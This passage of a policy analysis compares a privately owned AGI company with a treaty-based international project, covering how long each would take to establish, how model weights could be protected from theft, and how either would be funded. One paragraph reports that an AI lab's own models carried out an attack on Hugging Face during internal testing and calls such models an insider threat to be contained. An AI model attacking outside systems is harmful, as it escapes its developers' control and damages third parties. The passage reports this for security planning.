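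Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to stop unsafe releases, but wants a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. If officials had to publish their reasons and quickly defend them in court, they would find it harder to disguise a political or commercial motive as a safety concern. Foreigners would still have no right to use the models. They have fairly good reason to expect to keep their shares in an American AGI company, but much less reason to expect that they could always use its models.

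## Time to establish

Laws and treaties can protect foreign investors and allied governments only if they are in force before AGI arrives, so both kinds of proposal depend on how quickly they can be established. However, people who call one proposal faster than another are often measuring different things.

### Three clocks

Setting up an organisation has two stages. Its founders first reach an agreement, and the organisation then comes into legal existence, which may take years. After set-up, it still needs time to reach the technical frontier.

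Bostrom's claim that OGI could start immediately is about how soon it could be agreed on and legally exist. He doesn't need to add time for reaching the frontier, because the companies are already there. He separately doubts that a CERN-type laboratory could match a company's "breakneck development speed". His longest estimate, "many years or decades", is for how long the UN's modest 2024 proposals might take to grow into something like a strong regulatory agency, and doesn't apply to a small coalition that wants to build AGI.

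Forethought calls Intelsat quick because governments set it up in two years, from the American law to the signing of the first agreements. Popa-Fabre and colleagues write that mid-sized powers could produce frontier models "in the next few years". This is an estimate of when those countries will have enough chips, not of how long the negotiations would last.

### How long three international projects took

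The dates below come from Forethought's study of Intelsat, Kowarski's *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* (1961), and ITER's *History*. ITER is an international project to build an experimental fusion reactor in France.

| | Intelsat | CERN | ITER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal or public commitment | May 1961 | December 1949 | November 1985 |
| First agreement between governments | August 1964 (interim) | February 1952 (provisional) | 1986 (design only) |
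| Permanent agreement in force | February 1973 | September 1954 | October 2007 |
| Technical goal | First satellite April 1965, all continents 1969 | Main accelerator November 1959 | Still building |

President Kennedy asked his aides how to win the space race two days after the Soviet Union put the first man in space, and he announced the satellite system six weeks later. Congress passed the necessary law in August 1962. Britain and Canada asked for talks the following month, and European governments met three times in 1963 to decide whether and how to join. The Americans, the Europeans, Canada, Japan and Australia held their first joint meeting in Rome in February 1964 and signed the interim agreements six months later. Most of the three years and three months between Kennedy's speech and the signing therefore went on each side working out what it wanted.

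Forethought gives three reasons for Intelsat's speed. First, the United States wanted a quick success in space, and wanted to act before AT&T built a system for rich countries only and before new transatlantic telephone cables, planned for 1966, took away the satellites' customers. Second, it kept the talks small. Within a month of the law, its officials had decided to leave out developing countries and the UN, where they feared the Soviet Union would deliberately cause delays. The Europeans then negotiated as a bloc, which reduced the number of parties further. Third, the founders signed interim terms and left some of their disputes for later.

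Those disputes took longer to settle. Negotiations on the permanent agreements opened in February 1969, and the agreements took effect four years later, after three conferences and a long wait for two thirds of the members to sign. MacAskill's draft treaty also starts with interim terms, which might be the only ones that matter if AI improves very fast once AGI exists.

Talks on AGI could be slower than the Intelsat talks because the allies have more bargaining power and governments have less experience with the technology. By the 1960s, governments had treated communications networks as strategic assets for at least half a century, whereas Forethought thought in early 2025 that they had been seriously involved in regulating AGI for a year or two. But if AGI is enormously valuable, even a small share may be worth accepting quickly.

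### Why CERN was faster than ITER

CERN took longer than Intelsat to be legally established, but it reached a first agreement sooner. In June 1950, according to CERN's *Origins*, the American physicist Isidor Rabi proposed that UNESCO help set up regional laboratories. UNESCO's science director, Pierre Auger, then recruited physicists as personal advisers, not as official delegates. They worked on the plan for months before any government received a formal invitation. When governments met in December 1951, they had a complete agenda, and 11 countries signed a provisional agreement two months later. It required so little money that enough of them ratified it for it to take effect in under three months.

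The full treaty was slower. Twelve countries signed it in July 1953, and ratification took another 15 months. Meanwhile, the planners moved staff to Geneva and began digging in May 1954, and CERN had 120 employees by the time it legally existed. It had spent about 3.7 million Swiss francs by then, less than 3% of the expected cost of its first seven years, so the members would have lost fairly little if ratification had failed. An AGI project couldn't train frontier models that cheaply while it waited for ratification, but it could hire people, choose sites and design its security.

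Kowarski credits the project's ambitious goal, the scientists' involvement in every stage of planning, and the decision to start small. He directed one of the planning groups, so he was praising his own work, but the dates support him. CERN's founders also chose a field close enough to atomic energy to attract public money but far enough from it to avoid the secrecy. An AGI project would lack this advantage, because governments would want to keep secret the same research that would attract the money.

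Even with this good start, CERN finished its main accelerator five years after it gained legal existence and almost ten years after the first proposal. That was fast enough to stay ahead of the Brookhaven laboratory in the United States, which was building a similar machine. CERN could take five years without falling behind because nobody was bringing out a better accelerator every few months.

ITER took almost 22 years to become a legal entity, even though Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had backed the idea at their Geneva summit. An earlier, looser fusion collaboration, INTOR, had never reached the design phase, according to ITER's *40 years ago in Geneva* (2025). The summit didn't settle who would pay for the reactor or where it would stand. Governments began to discuss joint construction in 1991, according to the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics, and engineers delivered a detailed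 design in 1998. The members decided this design was too expensive. The United States left, the others spent about three years on a cheaper version, and the United States rejoined in 2003.

The members then needed 18 months to agree on a site, because six of them split evenly between France and Japan and they wanted a unanimous decision. In November 2004, Europe suggested going ahead in France with only China and Russia, which ITER (2025) says had a "sobering effect". CERN's council chose Geneva from four candidates within five months of its first meeting. MacAskill's plan would avoid a contest over a single site by putting half the data centres in the United States and spreading the rest among the other founders.

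The three cases suggest that governments move fastest when one of them has a deadline, few are involved, and the first agreement commits them to little. ITER had many equal partners and no deadline. MacAskill's plan has a leading country and only nine founders, but its first agreement would commit them to a great deal, including a ban on frontier training outside the project. Intelsat's speed is therefore closer to the best case for his plan than to an average one.

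A recent European project gives reason for the same caution. France, Germany and the European Commission planned to launch a non-profit "European Frontier AI Initiative" in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative*. *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that its funding, location and leadership were still undecided in February. Seven governments launched EFAI in December. It is probably the same project under a new name, and if so, it started at least eight months late.

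### Anthropic's 171 days

Anthropic took 171 days to go from its draft filing to its first day of trading. Intelsat's founders took seven times as long to go from Kennedy's speech to a signed agreement. When it announced the filing, Anthropic (2026) said it would have "the option to go public" once the regulator had finished its review. The listing required the agreement of the company, one regulator and enough buyers, but no parliamentary vote.

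However, this comparison favours OGI because Anthropic already existed. It was founded in 2021, according to Michigan Public's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* (2026), so it had spent five years hiring researchers, raising money and training models before it filed. A fair comparison would either count those years or let the international organisation also start with an existing company.

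The listing also gave foreign shareholders none of the protections that distinguish full OGI from the status quo, such as a treaty or a new law against seizure. They bought anyway, and the shares opened 34% above the offer price, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). This helps anyone who wants to widen ownership quickly, but it also means that AI companies can raise money without pressing Washington for stronger guarantees.

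Comsat is a rough guide to how long a private route takes when it needs new legislation. Congress took 15 months after Kennedy's speech to pass the law, and Comsat took another 22 months to sell shares. By then the governments were only two months from signing the Intelsat agreement. Setting up a company is therefore not always much faster than agreeing a small treaty, though a single example from the 1960s can't show that this would happen again.

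The parts of OGI would therefore take different amounts of time to establish. A president could pledge to respect foreign shareholders in a day, but a law might take a year or more, and a treaty several years. OGI's main advantage is that the company can keep working at the frontier in the meantime, whereas an international organisation can't start work until its members have agreed on at least interim terms.

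### Whether hiring the companies would save time

An international organisation could avoid much of the delay in reaching the frontier by hiring companies already there. Intelsat's first satellite went up only eight months after the founders signed because Comsat had already ordered it. The contractors in MacAskill's proposal would likewise bring their researchers and methods from the start.

Building a laboratory from nothing would be much slower. Popa-Fabre and colleagues observe that Meta seems to have struggled to reach the frontier despite having plenty of chips and data, partly because it had too few leading researchers. They use this to argue for bringing researchers home to the mid-sized countries. But it also suggests that their own proposal could struggle, because Meta could offer very high salaries without needing several governments to approve them.

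Hiring companies would do little to speed up the agreement itself. The governments would still have to settle votes, money and the ban on outside training, and they would also have to negotiate contracts with the companies. The allied coalition that MacAskill suggests could add no delay if its members formed it now, while the United States isn't interested, but it would add a long delay if they began only after a crisis.

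The safeguards could cause another delay. MacAskill's plan calls for data centres abroad and shut-down switches, but most of the world's AI computing capacity is American. The organisation could start in existing American data centres and add the safeguards later. Its other members would then have the least protection in the early years and would depend on the United States to allow the safeguards later. If they insisted on the safeguards first, they would lose much of the time saved by hiring a company.

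Long negotiations might also make the race worse. A company that expected a treaty to limit its training in three years would have good reason to train as much as it could before then. Governments could reduce this danger by agreeing on a temporary limit at the start, but they would have to negotiate that limit too.

### How much time there may be

OpenAI went from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, the model that prompted its president's remark about AGI, between 2023 and September 2026. About as much time passed between Kennedy's speech and the signing of the Intelsat agreement.

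Competitors in AI are also much closer behind the leader than they were in satellites. The United States launched its first communications satellite in 1958, the Soviet Union in 1965, and France and Germany in 1974. Intelsat's founders could negotiate for years without a foreign rival overtaking them. In November 2025, Popa-Fabre and colleagues put the best open models three to just over six months behind the best closed ones, depending on the comparison. A laboratory that matched today's frontier after three years of preparation would probably by then be well behind models that anyone could download.

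In the same month they reported that many experts expected superhuman general AI within five to ten years, which would mean between late 2030 and late 2035. They called such forecasts highly uncertain. AGI could come earlier because it doesn't have to be superhuman.

If governments firmly committed themselves in January 2027 and moved at Intelsat's speed, they would sign an interim agreement in April 2030. At CERN's speed, the organisation would be legally established in October 2031 and finish its main technical project in December 2036. At ITER's speed, it wouldn't legally exist until the end of 2048.

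If AGI arrives before 2030, an international organisation would probably be too late to develop it, which would be a decisive objection. Full OGI would probably be late as well, since it needs treaties and the consent of rival powers. OGI-N with somewhat wider ownership and a few public pledges could be ready in time, but it isn't very different from what exists now. Short timelines are therefore a strong reason not to wait for a treaty, but only weak support for the claim that OGI would solve the problems the treaty was meant to solve.

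If AGI arrives between 2030 and 2035, the organisation's design would matter more than whether it was set up as a company or by treaty. A small coalition that hired existing companies might be ready in time, but a new laboratory probably wouldn't have caught up with them. If AGI arrives later, security, funding and efficiency should count for more than a few years' difference in set-up time.

An organisation established after AGI arrives could still be useful. MacAskill expects much of the benefit to come afterwards, when the developer might need to pause for a few months on the way to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person). This supports his case only if the move from AGI to superintelligence is slow enough for governments to finish negotiating.

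When the talks begin may matter more than how long they last. If the commitment had to wait for a new president in January 2029 and the process then took as long as Intelsat's did, the agreement would come in April 2032.

Starting with a company and adding a treaty later, as Bostrom suggests, is sensible if nobody knows when AGI will arrive, but every new shareholder in a frontier company could lose money from a later ban on frontier training outside an international project. Forethought points out that speed might matter even if AGI is far away, because a joint project needs to be in place before a worse alternative is. American officials in the 1960s acted before AT&T had built its system. AI companies already have millions of customers, so the opportunity to act that early has partly gone.

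### Preparing a plan in advance

MacAskill suggests working out the best version of an international project now, in case an event suddenly changes political opinion and leaders move quickly to create one. He is more confident in this suggestion than in the project itself.

Intelsat's history partly supports him. A staff report for Lyndon Johnson called for a global satellite system in the autumn of 1960, so the idea was already available when a Soviet flight months later made Kennedy want one. But American officials had given little thought to how an international system would work, and more than three years passed before anyone signed. CERN's advisers had prepared the details as well as the idea, and governments signed a provisional agreement two months after they first met.

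Preparation can't remove conflicts of interest. ITER's members had a finished design in 2001 but needed six more years to establish the organisation, mainly because they had to agree on the site and the treaty. The most useful preparation for an AGI organisation would therefore cover the points governments are likely to disagree on, such as voting rights, the location of data centres, access to the models and the terms for contractors. It could include a short interim agreement for governments to sign before settling the rest.

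A ready-made plan is also dangerous if it contains mistakes, because leaders in a crisis may not read it closely. Critics still have time to restore the founders' consent that MacAskill's draft treaty omits. But MacAskill noted when Forethought published the draft that he doesn't currently plan to take the research further, so somebody else would have to do most of the work.

Supporters of OGI could prepare in the same way. Lawyers could draft an investment treaty and a bill to protect foreign shareholders, and engineers could test data-centre switches that need several countries' consent. This work does not require a willing president, and it would shorten the slowest parts of Bostrom's model if one took office.

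## Security of information and operations

The strongest protections against theft can take years to build, so a project that reaches AGI quickly may not be able to keep it secure. If a rival copied the system, the developer would lose the lead that both OGI-1 and MacAskill's plan rely on to allow a pause.

### What needs protecting, and from whom

Model weights need the most protection. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, explains that a developer needs data, research and a huge amount of computing power to produce weights, while a thief who has them needs only enough chips to run the model and knowledge of its basic structure, which the weights may reveal. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but RAND estimated that running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). The thief can also use the model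 without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

Research insights are much harder to contain than model weights, which are very large files and so easier to notice being copied. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some insights away. They recommend dividing the research so that few people know all of it.

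An AGI project also has to protect its plans and keep its data centres running. A saboteur could cut the power or secretly alter a model during training, and the alteration might be harder to discover than a theft.

Possible attackers range from hobbyists to intelligence agencies. RAND lists 38 ways to obtain model weights, including password theft, bribery and armed break-ins, and warns that a good defence against one type of attack may not stop another. The experts it interviewed disagreed about what the most capable states can do, but generally agreed that employees and other insiders are a serious risk.

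### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers that a system can probably stop. Each level includes all the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it can probably stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Secure logins and basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, in guarded data centres |
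| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, corporate spies and insiders | Very few people with access, and software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage, and hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Networks with almost no outside connections |

SL4 and SL5 differ in how much effort the attacking state makes. SL4 should stop operations that the leading cyber powers can carry out more than 100 times a year. SL5 covers the operations they reserve for a few important targets, with specialist teams assigned to each. AGI would almost certainly be one of those targets. MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought requires that nobody can steal the models "even as a result of state-level cyberattacks", which is close to SL5 and may be more than anyone can guarantee. *AI Security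 Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls protecting weights against the strongest attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security.

RAND assessed attackers' abilities in 2024, and AI has since made attacks cheaper. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote working attacks for them, in some cases for less than $50 a run. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix vulnerabilities, but a company that has kept the same protections since 2024 is probably less secure than it was then.

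### Where the leading companies stand

In mid-2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* assessed frontier AI companies' security at roughly SL3, which means they could probably stop a criminal gang but not a determined state. Anthropic had adopted some measures that go beyond SL3.

Anthropic's own statements are consistent with this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the company's list of attackers its current standard covers, which includes criminals, corporate spies and employees, but state programmes only if they use "broad-based and non-targeted techniques". Anthropic leaves protection against more serious state attacks to a higher standard.

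Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap said in May 2026 that the company doubted isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, Anthropic had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It aims to complete most of a long list of other security improvements by 1 July 2027. But it also thinks AI could dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, so some of these improvements may not be ready when the models that most need protection arrive.

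Other companies have promised less. According to the earlier comparison *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, only Anthropic had said it wanted to protect its models against states, and even it did not seem to be on track to do so. Google DeepMind's plans went no higher than SL4. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that some developers had made no public commitment to secure their weights.

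### Leaks and breaches

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights up to December 2025. This is weak evidence that none had occurred, because national security experts told RAND that most of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone soon put them online. In January 2024 Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a model. Both leaks began with a developer deliberately sharing weights with outsiders, which suggests that giving each member government a copy would be risky.

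The incidents that companies reported in 2026 were less serious, but Anthropic had several in a short time. In March it accidentally revealed information about the unannounced Mythos Preview, and then exposed source code for its programming tool, Claude Code. In April it learned that a few contractors at outside firms had gained unauthorised access to its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Nobody took weights or customer data, and Anthropic cut off the access on the day it confirmed the problem, which it could not have done if the contractors had copied the weights.

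In October the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, who was charged with trying to intercept private conversations (US Department of Justice, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data (Tucker, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, 2026). The court complaint doesn't explain what he meant to do with any recordings, so it is not evidence that a government sent him.

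Companies can also lose some of a model's value without losing its weights, through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. In September, Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported that the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency had accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and four other Chinese companies of distilling American models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies' joint advisory describes the campaigns as "industrial-scale". Distillation is a risk for any organisation that sells access to its models. MacAskill's organisation would sell access, while MAGIC would mainly share discoveries and so be much less exposed.

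An AI model can be an insider threat. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes an attack in July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI revealed a few days later that its own models had carried out the attack during internal testing. A developer therefore has to contain its models as well as protect them from theft. An international organisation created by treaty and a private company would face the same problem.

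### The case against an international body

Bostrom's main security objection to a CERN-type laboratory is that its staff would come from all over the world, perhaps with diplomatic protections. He asks how it could prevent spying or the theft of models before they were safe to release. He thinks the problem would be worst in a global project but still daunting in a broad coalition of allies.

A foreign government could threaten an employee's family at home, or place a spy among the people it nominates. Member states of international organisations often expect a fair share of the jobs, which would make it harder for the laboratory to reject their candidates. A company can hire and dismiss whomever it likes, within employment law.

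But American AI companies also employ many foreigners. The June export order was disruptive partly because it covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. If nationality is the problem, moving the work from a treaty organisation to a company doesn't solve it.

Immunity is a better argument against a treaty organisation. An international organisation's staff usually can't be prosecuted for their official acts, and the host country's police usually need permission to enter the organisation's premises. Spying is not an official act, but the organisation and the police might disagree about what an employee had done, and governments' delegates often have wider protection. At OpenAI, by contrast, the FBI made its arrest nine days after the company found the device. Similar cooperation with the police at an international laboratory might first require a decision by its director or a negotiation with the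 suspect's government.

The founders could avoid most of this problem by agreeing in the treaty to waive immunity for spying and to let police search the buildings. Under MacAskill's plan, the problem would hardly arise for engineers, because they would work for ordinary companies, but it would remain for the delegates who oversee them.

Rights to information are the most difficult part. One reward for joining Intelsat was free access to inventions and technical data, which helped members' own industries learn to build satellites. An AGI organisation would have to restrict such access, since each member with the full technical data would be another place to steal it from. It would then have to attract members without this benefit.

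Member governments would still need some technical information to vote on major decisions. If they knew nothing about a model's dangerous abilities or how engineers had tested it, they would have to trust the contractor or the United States. Secrecy could take away much of the influence that the voting rules were meant to give the allies.

### How a treaty organisation could protect itself

The simplest protection is to limit the number of member countries. Five of the nine founding countries in MacAskill's plan already share intelligence with each other. The other four have narrower agreements with the United States, but the organisation couldn't easily leave them out because it would need their help with chips.

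The organisation could give different people different levels of access. All members might use the finished models through a controlled connection, as ordinary customers do. Their governments might also receive test results, and a few vetted inspectors from each country might examine the models inside the laboratory without taking anything away. Only a small technical team could access the weights. The founders could also divide the weights among themselves as a check on the host. Inspections would give the allies evidence to inform their votes, but each inspector would learn secrets that a foreign agency might want.

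MacAskill expects a project with government involvement to be more secure than a private one. Governments can investigate staff, watch foreign intelligence services and share secret warnings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* partly supports him, saying that companies may lack the resources or information to protect themselves alone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that protecting research insights from the most capable states might require government support, as well as isolated buildings and limits on remote work and travel. Government protection can still fail. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

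A project that shares its benefits may also give other countries less reason to steal its models. MacAskill proposes benefits for countries in good standing partly for this reason. The offer should work fairly well for small countries that could never have built AGI. It is less convincing for China, which would receive perhaps 1% of the equity in return for giving up its own frontier training, and would then have even more to gain from a stolen model.

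### The private model by the same standard

Foreign shareholders have no right to see a company's code or weights, which is the private model's clearest security advantage. Under OGI, a sovereign wealth fund could own a tenth of AGI Corp and know little more about its research than any other investor. A very large shareholder might ask for a seat on the board, but the US government could refuse the request or limit what the director could know.

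Owning shares is unlikely to stop a rival state from stealing the company's model, however. Suppose China owned 20% of AGI Corp and a theft halved the company's value. China would have the whole model after bearing only a fifth of the loss. Bostrom's hope that investment would discourage sabotage is more plausible, since sabotage would cost rivals money without giving them AGI.

Under OGI-N, spies could target several companies. If each of five companies has an independent 5% chance of losing its weights in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A single project would be safer if its risk were lower than that. MacAskill thinks a monopoly would make the weights easier to secure, and this is probably right if the project can spend five companies' security budgets on one set of defences. But every intelligence service would then concentrate on the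 same target, and a successful theft would give the thief the world's only frontier model. OGI-1 would have the same advantage of having only one target to defend.

Competition also discourages spending on security. Isolated networks and strict access limits slow researchers down, and a company that accepts them may fall behind one that doesn't. Anthropic's prototypes suggest that the company takes this slowdown seriously. The US government could reduce the problem by requiring all frontier companies to meet the same standard.

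A stock-market listing adds the disclosure duties that worry Bostrom. Companies must tell investors about their finances, major contracts and risks, and competitors and foreign agencies can read the same documents. But regulators don't ask for weights or source code, and companies can usually keep trade secrets out of the contracts they publish. Anthropic's listing revealed much more about who controls the company than about how it trains Claude. Disclosure is therefore a fairly small disadvantage. It may even help, because shareholders who learn about a breach can demand better security. Bostrom also suggests listing on an exchange with lighter disclosure rules, such as the Cayman Islands exchange, but that would give investors less protection.

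The data centres abroad that Bostrom suggests as protection against seizure are a larger risk. A government that can seize a data centre can probably also copy the weights inside it, or let its intelligence service do so secretly. RAND warns that companies find it significantly harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against organisations within their borders. Bostrom recognises this and would spread the data centres only as far as security allows.

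MacAskill's plan has the same weakness, but greater, because it would put half the computing power outside the United States. Either kind of organisation could reduce the risk by keeping its newest models at home and running older ones abroad. Foreign governments would then hold less valuable models, so the foreign data centres would do less to deter the United States from breaking its commitments.

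Shut-down switches would create another vulnerability, because an enemy could stop the data centres by blocking messages from enough countries. The switches would therefore need their own protection against sabotage.

Compulsory vetting of staff would give OGI much of the government protection that MacAskill counts as an advantage of an international project. But strict vetting would exclude some foreign researchers, on whom the companies depend heavily, or take months to clear them. An international project might find it easier to vet its members' citizens, because their governments could help with the background checks, but it would then have to trust those governments' work.

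### Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was mainly an American effort with British and Canadian partners. Its military head, General Leslie Groves, tried to limit each worker to the information their job required. Bostrom notes that even Vice President Truman didn't know about the project until President Roosevelt died in April 1945. By then Soviet intelligence had been receiving secret reports on Allied bomb research for years.

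Its most valuable source was probably Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and British citizen. He arrived with the British team in 1943 and moved to the main laboratory at Los Alamos the following year. From there he gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The Americans had accepted British assurances that he was reliable.

Without the partnership, Fuchs would probably not have been at Los Alamos. But Theodore Hall, an American physicist, independently passed on information about the same bomb. David Greenglass, an American machinist, also spied at Los Alamos, and George Koval, who was born in Iowa, spied at other sites. The Soviet Union would therefore have learned a good deal from an entirely American project, though probably in less detail.

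The partnership made the failure worse but did not cause it. Most of these spies were Americans, and at least Fuchs and Hall acted largely out of political conviction. Limiting an AGI project to one country's citizens would not exclude people like Hall.

### A. Q. Khan and Urenco

Urenco was a more fully multinational project. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to develop centrifuges together for enriching uranium, which can then be used in power stations or, if enriched further, in bombs. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took a job in Amsterdam with a subcontractor of the Dutch partner. In 1974 he spent about two weeks at the enrichment plant in Almelo, helping to translate secret German documents about an advanced centrifuge. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with designs and information about suppliers. He went on to lead Pakistan's enrichment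 programme, and his network later supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

Khan was not from a member country and had no diplomatic immunity. He gained access through a poorly secured private subcontractor, which could also have happened in a purely Dutch programme. Anthropic's trouble with outside contractors in April 2026 was far less serious, but it also began at firms the company did not directly control.

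Multinational status did increase the damage. The German documents were in the Netherlands, and needed translating, because the countries were working together. Pakistan's first centrifuges followed a Dutch design, but later ones followed the German design. A purely Dutch programme might therefore have lost only the Dutch technology. Britain and West Germany also had to rely on Dutch security, much as the Americans had relied on British checks on Fuchs.

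An AGI organisation could reduce this risk by vetting everyone itself, including contractors' staff, rather than relying on a member's assurances. A private company with data centres or suppliers in several countries would need to do the same.

An international AGI organisation would have less time to recover from a security mistake than Urenco did. Pakistan needed roughly a decade after A. Q. Khan returned with stolen centrifuge designs to produce enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb, because it had to build the centrifuges and make them work. A country that stole AGI weights could start using the system as soon as it had enough chips.

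## Funding

Chips are the largest expense for a company that trains its own models. Bostrom expects private investors to pay most of the cost of AGI, while MacAskill's plan requires governments to pay most of it.

### What a developer has to pay for

The cost of a training run is the electricity plus a share of the chips' price, in proportion to how much of their working life the run uses. A computing cluster, the thousands of connected chips on which a developer trains its models, costs much more, because somebody has to buy all the chips before the run can start. If a cluster costs $20 billion and lasts four years, a three-month run uses up a sixteenth of its value, or $1.25 billion, and the cluster is free for other work the rest of the time. A company also has to pay for researchers, testing ideas that fail and serving its customers.

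In November 2025 Popa-Fabre and colleagues projected the cost of the leading run and the leading cluster.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Leading cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

The projection for training runs starts with an estimated $480 million for xAI's Grok 4, excluding salaries, and multiplies it by 2.4 each year, the growth rate from 2016 to 2024. The projection for clusters starts with $3 billion of hardware for Grok 3 and multiplies it by 1.9 each year. The researchers caution that the method has significant limitations and the figures are not annual budgets, since a leading company may pay for several such projects in a year.

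Companies' total spending in 2026 has been many times the projected cost of a training run. Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion and an operating loss of $1.3 billion in the first nine months, so its costs were about $34.5 billion. These totals are sums of figures from the company's filings, quoted in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Just over half of the spending, $17.5 billion, fell in the third quarter. The total includes the cost of serving customers and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations, so it doesn't show how much Anthropic spent on training.

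OpenAI's figures are less certain because it has not published a filing. It spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). In the first quarter of 2026, it spent $8.6 billion on research and development, including model training, according to shareholder documents reported by The Information and cited in *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026). That is more than seven times the projected cost of the year's leading training run. A government that budgeted for only one successful run would badly underestimate the cost of staying at the frontier.

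### Why the estimates differ so much

If the projections of Popa-Fabre and colleagues continued at the same rate until 2030, the leading training run would cost about $38 billion. MacAskill's forecast for Forethought is far higher, at $1 trillion for a run by the end of the decade. Popa-Fabre and colleagues also quote forecasts by Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI.

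| | Leading run | Leading cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Popa-Fabre and colleagues, 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |
| Belfield, 2028 | $1–10 billion | $10–100 billion |
| Aschenbrenner, 2028 | No figure quoted | Hundreds of billions |
| Popa-Fabre and colleagues, extended to 2030 | $38 billion | $74 billion |
| Belfield, 2030 | $10–100 billion | $100 billion–$1 trillion |
| Aschenbrenner, 2030 | No figure quoted | Over $1 trillion |
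| MacAskill, end of the decade | $1 trillion | No figure given |

Part of the gap comes from the assumed growth rate. The cost of a training run would have to multiply by about 4.6 each year to rise from $480 million in 2025 to $1 trillion in 2030, almost twice the historical rate. MacAskill refers to trends in computing power but gives no calculation. Popa-Fabre and colleagues' figures, however, may be too low. They projected runs of $1.1 billion by 2026, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected runs of $5–10 billion.

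MacAskill may also mean the cost of the whole cluster. If a $1 trillion cluster lasted four years, a three-month run would use up about $63 billion of its value, which is within Belfield's range for 2030. An organisation with no cluster would still have to buy or rent one, but the trillion dollars could pay for many runs.

### Where the money could come from

AI companies have raised very large sums from investors in 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced a private round of $65 billion in May, including $15 billion that large cloud companies had already promised. In November it raised roughly $118 billion more, before fees, from its listing and an accompanying private share sale.

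Public projects are much smaller. The European Future AI Initiative will start with a little over €1 billion (about $1.1 billion), according to Telecompaper. That would cover six days of Anthropic's costs at the third-quarter rate. CERN's budget is somewhat more than 1 billion Swiss francs a year, so Anthropic's November proceeds could fund CERN for more than 50 years. ITER is harder to compare because its members make most of the reactor's parts in their own countries and contribute those instead of cash.

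These comparisons show what governments have chosen to spend on research, which is less than they could spend. The United States' annual defence budget is many times what Anthropic raised in November. If governments came to see AGI as a matter of survival, they could raise more than any company. But the governments that founded the European laboratory started small even though they could already see what American companies were spending.

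Customers are the other large source of private money. Anthropic's revenue covered 97% of its costs in the third quarter, and most of it came from usage charges rather than subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). An international organisation could also earn money by selling access to its models, as MacAskill's proposed organisation would. MAGIC would have much less to sell, and a non-profit laboratory that publishes its research would struggle to charge for the results.

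Sovereign wealth funds and pension funds lie between public and private money. Bostrom calls them "already funded state accounts" because a government can invest through them without raising a new tax, as Singapore and Abu Dhabi did in Anthropic's May round. Using this money still has a cost, because the funds would otherwise have invested it elsewhere for the same savers and citizens. A few countries also hold most of it. A government with large debts and no such fund would have to borrow to take part on the same scale.

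### Dividing a trillion-dollar bill

In MacAskill's plan, founders pay in proportion to their equity. He doesn't say whether countries in good standing would pay for the 10% reserved for them. If they get it free, which would fit its purpose as a reward, the holders of the other 90% would have to cover the whole cost.

| | Equity | Share of the cost | Payment for a $1 trillion run |
|---|---|---|---|
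| United States | 52% | 57.8% | $578 billion |
| Eight other founders | 15% | 16.7% | $167 billion |
| Other buyers | 23% | 25.6% | $256 billion |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | None | None |

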